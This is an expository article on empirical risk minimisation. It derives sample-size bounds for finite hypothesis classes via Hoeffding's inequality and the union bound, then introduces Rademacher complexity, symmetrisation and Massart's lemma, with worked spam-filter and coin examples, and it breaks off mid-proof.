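# How the size of a growing hypothesis class sets the sample requirement: Rademacher complexity bounds for empirical risk minimisation

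## Why does a hypothesis chosen for its low training error look better than it is?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from a set of candidate predictors, the one with the lowest average error on a sample of data. The classical question about ERM, as Zhao (2026) states it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is how large the sample must be for the chosen predictor to come close to the best one in the set. The answer depends on the size of the set, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good predictor but also more likely to contain a poor one that happens to do well on the sample. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a set of predictors can match random noise, quantify this effect. They are especially useful when the learner enlarges the set as data accumulate.

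### Risk, true and empirical

In a spam filter, an example z is one email together with its correct label, spam or legitimate. A hypothesis h is a rule that labels any email. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner chooses from, and N is the number of rules in H when H is finite. The loss of h on an example is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly h does on that example. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so an average loss is an error rate.

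The theory assumes that the learner's n examples are independent and that they and all future emails come from the same distribution. Real data can easily violate this. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model that is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where none of the guarantees below would hold.

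Two averages matter:

- the true risk L(h), which is the expected loss of h on a fresh example;
- the empirical risk L̂(h), which is the average loss of h on the n examples in the sample.

The learner can compute the empirical risk L̂(h) of any rule h, but not its true risk L(h). The empirical risk minimiser ĥ is a rule in H with the lowest L̂. Its generalisation gap, L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ), is the amount by which its empirical risk understates its true risk. Its excess risk is L(ĥ) − L(h\*), where the comparison hypothesis h\* is the rule in H with the lowest true risk. Suppose ĥ errs on 3% of the sample and 5% of all email, while h\* errs on 4% of all email. The generalisation gap is then two percentage points and the excess risk is one.

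### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose first that there is no choice to make, because someone wrote down a single rule h before collecting any data. The n losses of h are then independent draws with mean L(h), and their average is as likely to err on the harsh side as on the flattering side, roughly speaking. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits the size of the error. For losses in [0,1],

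P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε turns this into a guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term is 0.039, so a rule that errs on 10% of 1,000 emails has a true error rate of at most 13.9%, at 95% confidence. A two-sided guarantee replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the margin to 0.043. The 95% refers to the draw of the sample. On average, at most five samples in a hundred give this particular rule an error rate that is 0.039 or more below its true one.

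The proof is short, and one step in it matters later. For any λ > 0, consider the random quantity exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))). Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a, bounds the probability above by exp(−λε) times the mean of this quantity. Because the n losses are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one for each example. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²/(8n²)) when the loss lies in [0,1]. Together they give

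E exp( λ(L(h) − L̂(h)) ) ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ),

and the choice λ = 4nε produces exp(−2nε²).

### The best of many fair coins

None of this applies to ĥ, because the learner used all n examples to choose it. Its loss on the first example therefore depends on the other n − 1, so the mean no longer splits into a product and the proof fails. Each rule looks better than it is on a small set of samples, and these sets differ from rule to rule. In a class of 1,000 rules, up to fifty on average may have a training error at least 0.039 below their true error. ERM picks the rule with the lowest training error, so it tends to pick one of these. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye.

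The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the content of the emails. Every rule then has a true risk of 1/2, and scoring a rule on n examples is like flipping a fair coin n times, with heads for a right answer. Scoring a class of N rules is like doing this with N coins. Abu-Mostafa uses a small example in his machine learning lectures at Caltech. One fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads ten times out of ten. Among 1,000 fair coins, the chance that at least one does so is about 62.4% (the lecture's rounded figure is 63%).

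For larger numbers of flips, let M be the lead of the best coin, meaning its share of heads minus 1/2. The quantity exp(λM) is at most the sum of the corresponding quantities for all N coins, since the best coin is one of them. By the last displayed inequality, the mean of that sum is at most N·exp(λ²/(8n)). Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of a mean is at most the mean of the exponential, then gives

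E M ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/(8n),

and the best choice, λ = √(8n ln N), yields

E M ≤ √( ln N / (2n) ).

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives the same argument for normally distributed variables. The argument does not assume that the coins are independent, so the limit holds for any N rules, however similar they are. For independent coins, the limit is only slightly higher than the average lead. The share of heads in n flips is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/(2√n), and *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables as √(2 ln N) minus a correction that shrinks slowly as N grows. The third column below uses a more accurate approximation, for up to 100 million draws, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan,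 Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). All figures are for n = 1,000 flips.

| Number of fair coins N | Lead by the formula √(ln N/(2n)) | Closer estimate of the average lead | Average heads of the best coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 551 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 577 |

With one coin there is no selection, so there is no bias. With 1,000 coins, the winner's average lead exceeds 0.039, the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single coin at 95% confidence. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 coins increases the lead by only about half, because the lead depends on the logarithm of the number of coins. The number of flips has a stronger effect, since quadrupling it halves every lead in the table.

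If every coin is fair, it doesn't matter which one ERM picks, and the only error is that the chosen coin's score overstates its true rate of heads. If the coins differ, ERM can also pick a worse coin. Suppose we add one coin that lands heads 54% of the time to the million fair coins. After 1,000 flips it shows about 540 heads, while the fair coin with the most heads shows about 577, so ERM nearly always picks a fair coin. After 10,000 flips the fair coin with the most heads shows only about 52.4% heads, so ERM nearly always picks the 54% coin.

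Some classes are so large that the empirical risk carries no information. In Seldin's example, a learner must predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample has size n, and the class contains every assignment of "even" or "odd" to the 2n numbers. Some rule in the class therefore always fits the sample perfectly. On the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, that rule can do no better than guess, so its empirical risk is 0 while its expected true risk is at least 1/4.

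### Uniform convergence as the remedy

One solution is to score ĥ on fresh examples that played no part in choosing it. Hoeffding's inequality then applies again, because ĥ is fixed independently of the new data. But the resulting guarantee covers only the rule the learner chose, and it cannot be used to predict, before any data arrive, how good that rule will be. It also holds only if the fresh data are not used to choose the rule. As Seldin points out, a learner who compares several finished models on a held-out set and keeps the best has selected again, so the winner's score on that set is biased.

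Learning theory instead asks for a guarantee that covers every rule in the class at once. Uniform convergence holds for H when the largest discrepancy in the class,

sup over h in H of | L(h) − L̂(h) |,

tends to zero in probability as n grows. ("Sup" is the supremum, which for a finite class is just the maximum.) Whichever rule the sample leads the learner to, that rule is a member of H, so the guarantee covers it. The order of the words matters here. Hoeffding's inequality provides, for each rule, a high probability that the sample is fair to it. Uniform convergence provides a high probability that the sample is fair to all of them.

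A limit on this discrepancy also limits the excess risk. Write

L(ĥ) − L(h\*) = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h\*)] + [L̂(h\*) − L(h\*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. If no rule in H has a discrepancy above ε/2, each outer bracket is at most ε/2 and the excess risk is at most ε. Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis is enough to bound the last bracket, because h\* does not depend on the sample. The first bracket is harder to bound because ĥ does depend on the sample, and its bound depends on the size of the class. For a finite class of N rules, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ln N.

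The idea goes back to 1933, when Glivenko and Cantelli proved that the share of a sample below a threshold approaches the true probability for all thresholds simultaneously (recounted in Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*). In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) replaced thresholds with arbitrary classes of events and worked out when the convergence holds.

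### Why anyone lets the class grow

If selection from a large class is the source of the trouble, a small class looks like the safe choice. The difficulty is that the excess risk compares ĥ only with the best rule in H, and that rule may be bad. Let h₀ be the best possible predictor of any kind, inside the class or outside it. Then, following Nagler (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*,

L(ĥ) − L(h₀) = [L(ĥ) − L(h\*)] + [L(h\*) − L(h₀)].

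The first bracket is the estimation error, which is the excess risk within the class. It depends on the sample and, where uniform convergence holds, shrinks as n grows. The second is the approximation error, which is the gap in risk between the best rule in the class and the best possible predictor. It does not depend on the sample, so for a fixed H it stays the same however large n is.

Suppose x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its correct label is 1 when x lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 otherwise. The learner cuts the interval into k equal pieces and considers every rule that gives a constant label on each piece, so the class contains N = 2ᵏ rules. With k = 10, the best rule still errs on parts of the two pieces that contain 1/3 and 2/3, and its true risk is 0.067. Raising k to 100 lowers the best rule's true risk to 0.007 but increases N from 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰.

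For the estimation error, the coin calculation can be used again. It needed only losses in [0,1], so √(ln N/(2n)) also limits the average of the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) over any class of N rules. The last bracket in the decomposition of the excess risk averages to zero, because h\* is a fixed rule. The average excess risk is therefore at most √(ln N/(2n)). Adding the approximation error gives a ceiling on the average true risk of ĥ:

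| Examples n | k = 10 pieces (N = 1,024) | k = 100 pieces (N ≈ 10³⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.067 + 0.059 = 0.126 | 0.007 + 0.186 = 0.193 |
| 100,000 | 0.067 + 0.006 = 0.073 | 0.007 + 0.019 = 0.025 |

The coarse class has the better guarantee with 1,000 examples, but with 100,000 the fine class's guarantee is better by a factor of almost three. Further data would barely help a learner who stayed with ten pieces, because the approximation error of 0.067 would remain. The guarantees are upper bounds, and the actual risk can be well below them, but the approximation errors of 0.067 and 0.007 are exact.

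Nagler concludes that, in general, the complexity of the class should increase with n to keep the two errors in balance, and adds that theorists seldom make this explicit because their bounds hold for every n. To make it explicit, we replace the single class H with a growing class H_n, which has size N_n when finite. The learner sets the schedule before seeing any data, for instance 10 pieces for 1,000 examples and 100 pieces for 100,000. The class can then become very large, provided that ln N_n stays small compared with n.

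## How many samples does a finite class need?

The ceilings in the last table are averages over all the samples a learner might draw, but a learner who has drawn one sample usually wants a guarantee that holds with high probability for that sample. The sample requirement is the smallest n for which the excess risk L(ĥ) − L(h\*) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the loss of accuracy the learner will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated chance of drawing a misleading sample. For a class of a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, about 7,450 examples are enough. The usual textbook formula gives about 14,000, and the difference is entirely due to how the proof treats h\*.

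### Three parts of the excess risk

In the decomposition above, the excess risk is the sum of three terms: the gap at ĥ, L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ); the training difference, L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h\*), which is at most zero; and the gap at h\*, L̂(h\*) − L(h\*). Only the gap at ĥ needs a bound that holds for every hypothesis in the class.

ERM can choose a poor rule if that rule's empirical risk is too low or if h\*'s is too high. Overestimating any other rule's risk does no harm, because it only makes ERM less likely to pick that rule. So the proof needs one direction of Hoeffding's inequality for all N rules, and the other direction for h\* alone.

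The largest gap in the class can exceed the gap at ĥ, since ERM need not pick the rule with the largest gap. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, list this among the weaknesses of the method. In the limit of large samples, however, no weaker condition is enough for ERM to be consistent, meaning that the true and empirical risks of ĥ both converge to the lowest true risk in the class. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, states this as what he calls the key theorem of the field: for bounded losses, ERM is consistent if and only if the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) over the class converges to zero in probability. The condition is one-sided, like the requirement on the gap at ĥ. *Basic statistical learning* gives the theorem for "non-trivial" consistency, which excludes classes in which one rule has the lowest loss on every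 possible example, since ERM would find such a rule however misleading the other training errors were.

### The union bound over N rules

Fix a margin t and consider the event that a particular rule h looks better than it is by t or more, so that L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ t. By Hoeffding's inequality this event has probability at most exp(−2nt²). The union bound states that the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With one event for each of the N rules,

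P( some h in H has L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ N exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/2 and solving for t gives t = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ). So with probability at least 1 − δ/2, every rule in the class, including ĥ, has a gap below t.

The other half of δ goes to h\*. Hoeffding's inequality in the opposite direction shows that L̂(h\*) − L(h\*) is below √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Using the union bound once more, the chance that either statement fails is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

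L(ĥ) − L(h\*) ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Solving for n shows that the excess risk is at most ε as soon as

n ≥ ( √ln(2N/δ) + √ln(2/δ) )² / (2ε²).

The size of the class enters only through the log-cardinality term, ln N, because Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially in t². With a million rules and δ = 0.05, the failure probability for each rule can be at most 0.025 divided by a million, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The margin at that probability is only 2.2 times as wide as the margin for one rule at probability 0.025.

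The union bound holds whether or not the N events are independent. It is nearly exact if they rarely happen together. It is loose if the rules are similar, because the same samples are then misleading about many rules and the sum counts those samples repeatedly. The formula's value of n is therefore always sufficient, but a particular class may need fewer samples.

### The textbook version

Textbooks usually control both directions for the whole class. Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010), in *Concentration of Measure*, hold every training error in the class within a margin s of the true error, and the excess risk is then at most 2s by the argument already given for uniform convergence. There are now 2N events to exclude, two for each rule, so s = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ). This is the version in Kandasamy's lecture slides *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning*, and Bousquet and colleagues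 reach the same bound on the excess risk. Setting 2s equal to ε gives

n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / ε².

The table compares the two formulas for ε = δ = 0.05, rounded up to whole examples.

| Number of rules N | Three-part bound | Textbook bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,358 | 8,478 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,453 | 14,004 |
| 10⁹ | 9,417 | 19,530 |
| 10¹² | 11,302 | 25,056 |

Seldin calls two-sided control of everything the "lazy" approach, and remarks that a more careful count of the events can save a factor of ln 2. The proof needs N events for the class and one for h\*, so N + 1 instead of 2N, but if all of them share δ equally, the figure for a million rules falls only from 14,004 to 13,449. Sharing δ unequally reduces it much more. An equal share leaves h\* with about a millionth of δ. Giving h\* half of δ barely affects the other rules, because halving their share adds only ln 2 to a logarithm of about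 17, and it lowers the requirement to 7,453. The best division gives h\* about 70% of δ and lowers the requirement by only about 70 more examples.

At n = 7,453, the gap at ĥ can be as large as 0.034 and the gap at h\* as large as 0.016, which add up to 0.05. The textbook proof limits both gaps to 0.025, and it takes 14,004 examples to limit the gap at ĥ that tightly. As N grows, the textbook sample size rises toward four times the three-part sample size.

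The textbook version needs more examples, but it also gives a two-sided bound on the true error of every rule in the class. This is useful to a learner who wants to report a range for the true error of several rules, not only use the one that ERM picks.

### What drives the number

A spam filter with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰ possible configurations, or about a million rules. A filter with 40 settings has about 10¹². Doubling the number of settings squares the size of the class, but the number of emails needed rises only from about 7,450 to about 11,300. Over the range in the table, each tenfold increase in N requires roughly 630 to 700 more examples.

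The sample requirement depends much more strongly on the tolerance ε than on class size. It grows as 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies n by four, and reaching ε = 0.025 with a million rules takes about 29,800 examples. The requirement grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, as it does in class size. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the allowed probability of a misleading sample fifty times smaller, and raises the earlier figure for a million rules to about 10,900.

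To estimate the error of a single fixed classifier, *Learning Theory* gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which is 738 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. Choosing from a million classifiers thus takes about ten times as many examples.

The requirement also depends on whether the learner wants a high-probability guarantee or only a bound on the average excess risk. The coin calculation limited the average excess risk to √(ln N/(2n)), which is at most 0.05 for a million rules once n reaches about 2,760. Deriving a bound on the average from the high-probability guarantee instead gives a larger sample requirement. Kandasamy does this by adding δ to the textbook bound, to cover the samples on which the guarantee fails, and then setting δ = 1/√n. The resulting formula requires about 21,000 examples for the same number of rules and the same average excess risk. The two requirements depend on ln N in the same way and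 differ only in constants and a small additional logarithm in n.

### What may the comparison hypothesis depend on?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the gap at h\* only if h\* does not depend on the sample. This condition holds because h\* is the rule with the lowest true risk, which depends on the distribution of the examples and not on which examples the learner draws. The learner does not know this distribution, and does not need to know h\* for the inequality to apply.

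The comparison hypothesis h\* can change as n grows. In the interval example, it is the best rule with 10 pieces when n = 1,000 and the best rule with 100 pieces when n = 100,000. The bound is a separate statement for each n, and no step of the proof connects one sample size to another. For each n, h\* only has to be fixed before the sample is drawn. This holds because the schedule fixes H_n in advance, which also fixes its best member.

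The step that bounds the gap at h\* fails if someone picks the comparison hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose we return to the million fair coins, with heads for a right answer, and compare ĥ with the coin that did worst in 1,000 flips. The best coin shows about 577 heads on average, so by symmetry the worst shows about 423. The worst coin's empirical risk is then about 0.577, but its true risk is 0.5. The gap of about 0.077 is larger than the 0.043 margin used for h\* in the proof at n = 1,000.

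The final bound still holds despite this failure when the comparison rule comes from H. No member of H has a lower true risk than h\*, so the excess risk of ĥ relative to any other member, however it was chosen, is at most its excess risk relative to h\*. The bound can fail when the comparison rule comes from outside H. Bousquet and colleagues describe a function that gives the right label on every training example and the wrong label everywhere else, so its true risk exceeds its empirical risk by 1. Reversing their construction gives a counterexample to the bound. Consider a rule that is wrong on every training email and right on all others, and suppose that no single email has an appreciable probability of turning up again. The rule's empirical risk is 1 and its true risk is essentially 0. Every ĥ does at least as well as this rule on the sample, so the training difference is at most zero,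 as the proof requires. Yet the excess risk of ĥ relative to the rule is essentially L(ĥ), which may be 0.3 or more at any sample size.

A finite class always has a best member, meaning a rule with the lowest true risk. If several rules tie, any of them can be taken as the best, provided that the choice does not depend on the sample. An infinite class may have no best member. For example, suppose that x is uniform between 0 and 1, that the correct label is always 0, and that for every t with 0 < t ≤ 1 the class contains the rule that assigns the label 1 exactly when x is below t. Each rule has true risk t, so the risks get arbitrarily close to 0, but no rule has risk 0.

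We can avoid this by comparing ĥ with the infimum of the true risks, the largest number that none of them falls below. Before the draw, we choose a rule h′ in the class whose true risk is within η of the infimum, and use it in place of h\* in the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess over the infimum is then at most the bound plus η. This holds for every η > 0, so the bound also holds without η. Kandasamy shows that this step is even simpler in the two-sided version, because a single favourable event covers all choices of h′. For an infinite class, the union bound over N rules is no longer available, but the methods that replace it can treat the comparison hypothesis in the same way.

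### What the proof assumes, and what it costs to relax it

Violating the independence assumption causes the most drastic failures. Seldin sets an exercise that asks for identically distributed variables whose average always misses the true mean by at least 1/2. One solution is to flip a fair coin once and write down the result n times. The average is then 0 or 1 while the mean is 1/2, however large n is. Milder dependence increases the number of examples needed. If every message in a collection of spam appears in ten identical copies, n emails carry only as much information as n/10 independent ones, so the learner needs about 74,500 emails instead of 7,450.

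The proof also assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the sample. If the two distributions differ by at most τ in the probability they give to any event, each true risk shifts by at most τ, because losses lie between 0 and 1, and the excess risk grows by at most 2τ. More data from the sample's distribution will not reduce this term.

The constant in the bound depends on the range of the loss. If losses range over an interval of width w instead of 1, Hoeffding's margin is w times as wide and the sample requirement is w² times as large for the same ε. With losses between 0 and 10, a learner would therefore need a hundred times as many examples to reach an excess risk of 0.05, although it would probably accept a larger ε. Nagler states the finite-class bound for losses between −B and B and takes B = 1 for classification. That interval has width 2, so the margin is twice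 as wide as necessary for errors counted as 0 or 1. The finite-class theorem of Lafferty and colleagues has the same doubled margin, although the version of Hoeffding's inequality they prove earlier would allow half of it. Combining their margin with the textbook argument gives about 56,000 examples for a million rules, four times as many as the narrower margin requires.

Some losses have no upper limit. The squared error in a regression problem, for instance, is bounded only if the data and the predictions are. The proof uses boundedness in a single place, Hoeffding's lemma, and Nagler points out that one can assume the conclusion of the lemma directly. A loss X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if

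E exp( λ(X − E X) ) ≤ exp( λ²σ²/2 ) for every λ,

which means roughly that large deviations are no more likely than for a normal variable with variance σ². If every rule in the class has a loss of this kind, the formulas above hold with n replaced by n/(4σ²). A loss in [0,1] has σ = 1/2 at worst, which gives back the original version. Heavier tails need different tools, and they can be very costly. Vapnik gives bounds for unbounded losses under a condition on their p-th moments. He notes that convergence can be fast when the condition holds for some p above 2, but becomes arbitrarily slow when it holds only for p close to 1.

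The learner must also fix the class before the draw, and N has to count every rule in it, not just a shortlist that the sample helped to choose. Suppose a learner has a good filter with a true error of 1% and, after seeing 7,453 emails, adds the rule of Bousquet and colleagues that is right on exactly those emails and wrong on all others. The class now has two members, and the formula with N = 2 would limit the excess risk to 0.033. But the good filter is practically certain to make some errors on the sample, so ERM picks the memorising rule, and the excess risk is about 0.99. The bound fails at ĥ because the union bound covers only rules that were in the class before the draw. A safe remedy is to take N as the size of a larger class, named in advance, that contains every rule the sample could have led the learner to consider. The bound then depends on the logarithm of that larger number.

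Exact minimisation, finally, is more than the proof needs. Nagler observes that the argument goes through for any algorithm whose output has an empirical risk no higher than that of h\*, and that this is plausible for most methods that use the empirical risk as a training criterion. This matters in practice because finding the exact minimiser of the 0–1 loss is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known. If the algorithm only comes within ρ of the lowest empirical risk, then L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h\*) is at most ρ instead of zero, and the bound becomes

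L(ĥ) − L(h\*) ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) + ρ.

More data do not shrink ρ. A learner who still wants a total of ε has to fit the two statistical terms into ε − ρ, which multiplies the required sample size by (ε/(ε − ρ))². With a million rules, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the requirement rises from about 7,450 to about 11,650 examples. This one percentage point of slack in the training error raises the requirement slightly more than squaring the size of the class would. If ρ reaches 0.05, no sample is large enough.

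## What does Rademacher complexity add to counting hypotheses?

The union bound counts every rule separately, however alike the rules are. Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measurement of how well the class can match random noise on the examples. For a finite class with no special structure, this gives a looser bound, which requires about 25,400 examples for a million rules instead of 7,450. The measurement helps when many rules behave alike on the data, and it also works for infinite classes, which the union bound does not cover.

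### Definition and three small cases

Let F be the loss class, which contains one function f for each rule h and sends an example to the loss of h on it. Fix a sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and give each example an independent random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on S is

Rad_S(F) = E_σ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ).

For each sequence of signs, we find the function in F that correlates best with it. Averaging these best correlations over all sequences, with the examples fixed, gives Rad_S(F). The expected Rademacher complexity, Rad_n(F), is the average of Rad_S(F) over the draw of the sample.

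Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate the random signs by a kind of cross-validation. They split the sample at random into two halves and compare a rule's error rates on them. If the examples in one half get the sign +1 and the rest get −1, the difference in error rates is (2/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ). When, for most splits, some rule in the class does much better on one half than on the other, samples of this size give poor estimates of the true risks.

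Three cases are easy to compute by hand.

- If F contains a single function, there is nothing to choose. Each σᵢ has mean zero, so the complexity is 0.
- Suppose that F comes from a spam rule and its opposite, which gives the other label to every email. If the first has loss f(zᵢ), the second has 1 − f(zᵢ). Subtract 1/2 from every loss, which changes both correlations by the same mean-zero amount. The two correlations are then negatives of each other, and the larger is half the absolute value of the average of n random signs. With n = 2 that average is 1, 0, 0 or −1, so the complexity is 1/4. For large n it is about 0.4/√n, or 0.013 at n = 1,000.
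- If F takes the values 0 and 1 and can produce every pattern of losses on the sample, some function is 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 wherever it is −1. Its correlation is the share of positive signs, which averages 1/2.

For classification these values have a simple reading. Flip the label of every example whose sign is +1. The flipped labels are fair coin flips, and a short calculation shows that

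Rad_S(F) = 1/2 − (average lowest error rate that the class reaches on coin-flip labels).

On random labels, a single rule errs half the time on average, while a class that can produce every pattern always contains a rule that makes no errors. The lead over 1/2 is the same one that the best of the fair coins had earlier, so the complexity of a class of N independent coins is the average lead of the best coin.

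### From noise to a bound on the gap

Let Φ be the supremum of the gap L(h) − L̂(h) over all rules h in the class. The proof shows that Φ is close to its average on most samples and that this average is at most 2 Rad_n(F).

The largest gap depends on all n examples, but not strongly on any one of them. Replacing one example moves each L̂(h) by at most 1/n, because losses lie in [0,1], and so it moves Φ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality (1989) applies to any function g of n independent inputs for which replacing the i-th input changes g by at most cᵢ, whatever the other inputs are:

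P( g − E g ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ cᵢ² ).

To prove it, reveal the inputs one at a time and keep track of the expected value of g given the inputs revealed so far. This expectation begins at E g and ends at g. Revealing the i-th input changes it by some amount Dᵢ, which has mean zero given the earlier inputs. Because the inputs are independent, the i-th one carries no information about the later ones, so Dᵢ stays within an interval of length cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the conditional mean of exp(λDᵢ) by exp(λ²cᵢ²/8). Multiplying these bounds together, from the last input back to the first, gives

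E exp( λ(g − E g) ) ≤ exp( λ² Σ cᵢ² / 8 ),

and Markov's inequality with λ = 4t/Σcᵢ² finishes the proof.

For the largest gap, every cᵢ is 1/n and their squares add up to 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

Φ ≤ E Φ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term is the margin Hoeffding's inequality gives for one rule fixed in advance. The size of the class affects only E Φ.

To bound E Φ, imagine a second sample S′ = (z′₁, …, z′ₙ) from the same distribution. The learner never collects this "ghost" sample, which exists only in the proof. Let L̂′(h) be the average loss of h on it. The true risk L(h) is the mean of L̂′(h) over draws of S′, so

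E Φ = E_S sup_h E_S′ [ L̂′(h) − L̂(h) ] ≤ E sup_h [ L̂′(h) − L̂(h) ].

The inequality holds because choosing the best rule separately for each ghost sample does at least as well as choosing one rule for all of them. The true risk, which nobody can compute, has now disappeared, and only a difference between two averages remains:

E Φ ≤ E sup over f of (1/n) Σ ( f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ) ).

The examples zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping them leaves all probabilities unchanged. A swap reverses the sign of the i-th difference for every f at once. The expectation is therefore the same for any fixed choice of swaps, and also when fair coins decide which pairs to swap:

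E Φ ≤ E sup over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ( f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ) ).

Finally, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Splitting the expression into a part with the ghost examples and a part with the real ones leaves two terms. Each equals Rad_n(F), since −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2 Rad_n(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

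Introducing the ghost sample and the signs is called symmetrisation, and the factor 2 comes from its last step. How loose that step is depends on the class. For the class of fair coins, the expected largest gap is exactly Rad_n(F), so the bound is twice as large as it needs to be. The bound is tight for the class of all rules that are right on at most n emails and wrong on every other, provided no single email has an appreciable probability of turning up. Some rule in this class is right on the whole sample, so the largest gap is always 1. The class also produces every loss pattern on the sample, so 2 Rad_n(F) is also 1, and therefore no factor smaller than 2 works for all classes.

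For the class that can produce every pattern, the bound on the gap is 1 plus a margin, which holds for any losses in [0,1].

#### Uncountable classes

The proof takes the mean of a supremum, which may not exist for an uncountable class because a supremum of uncountably many random variables need not be a random variable. The classical ghost-sample proof uses the event that some rule's error on the ghost sample exceeds its error on the real one by at least a given amount. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) constructs a class, made up of the rule "always 0" and rules that mark a single point, for which this event lies outside the Borel sets, the usual collection of sets to which probability theory assigns probabilities. The event still has a well-defined probability once we also admit all subsets of sets of probability zero. Gupta proves that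 this weaker property is enough for the classical argument when the correct labelling is measurable, and that it holds for every class whose rules come from one measurable formula in the parameters and the input. Classes that people train nearly always have this form.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) have also checked the whole argument by computer. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, they proved McDiarmid's inequality, symmetrisation and the final bound in the proof-checking language Lean, first for countable classes and then for classes with a countable dense subset and losses that vary continuously with the parameters. They found that the expected loss must also vary continuously with the parameters, a condition they could not find stated as a ready-made lemma in the textbooks. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) report in *AI4SLT* that they also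 uncovered unstated assumptions when formalising a related body of theory in Lean.

### Excess risk, and a version the learner can compute

The three-part decomposition carries over unchanged. The largest gap bounds the gap at ĥ, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at h\*. Giving each statement half of δ yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L(h\*) ≤ 2 Rad_n(F) + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ).

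The learner does not know Rad_n(F), because it is an average over samples from an unknown distribution. Rad_S(F) involves only the sample, and it is close to Rad_n(F), because replacing one example moves it by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality thus applies a second time. Bandeira and colleagues give the resulting bound, valid for every rule in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2 Rad_S(F) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

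The margin is three times as wide because the largest gap contributes one unit and the complexity, which is multiplied by 2, contributes two. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to the difference Φ − 2 Rad_S(F), gives a slightly narrower margin. Changing one example moves this difference by at most 3/n, and the difference has mean at most zero, so ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin falls from 0.129 to 0.116, compared with 0.039 when Rad_n(F) is known.

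### Massart's lemma: back to the logarithm

For a finite class, an exponential-moment argument bounds the complexity in terms of the square root of the logarithm of the class size. This lemma is named after Massart, whose *Some Applications of Concentration Inequalities to Statistics* (2000) includes it in an appendix of inequalities he described as more or less classical.

Let A be a finite set of vectors a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and let r be the length of the longest one. Then

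E max over a in A of (1/n) Σ σᵢ aᵢ ≤ r √(2 ln |A|) / n.

The proof that Kakade and Tewari (2008) give in *Massart's Finite Class Lemma and Growth Function* follows the earlier calculation for the best of N coins. Let μ be the expected maximum of Σ σᵢaᵢ. As before, exp(λμ) is at most the sum, over all vectors in A, of the mean of exp(λ Σ σᵢaᵢ), for any λ > 0. Because the signs are independent, each of these means is a product of factors

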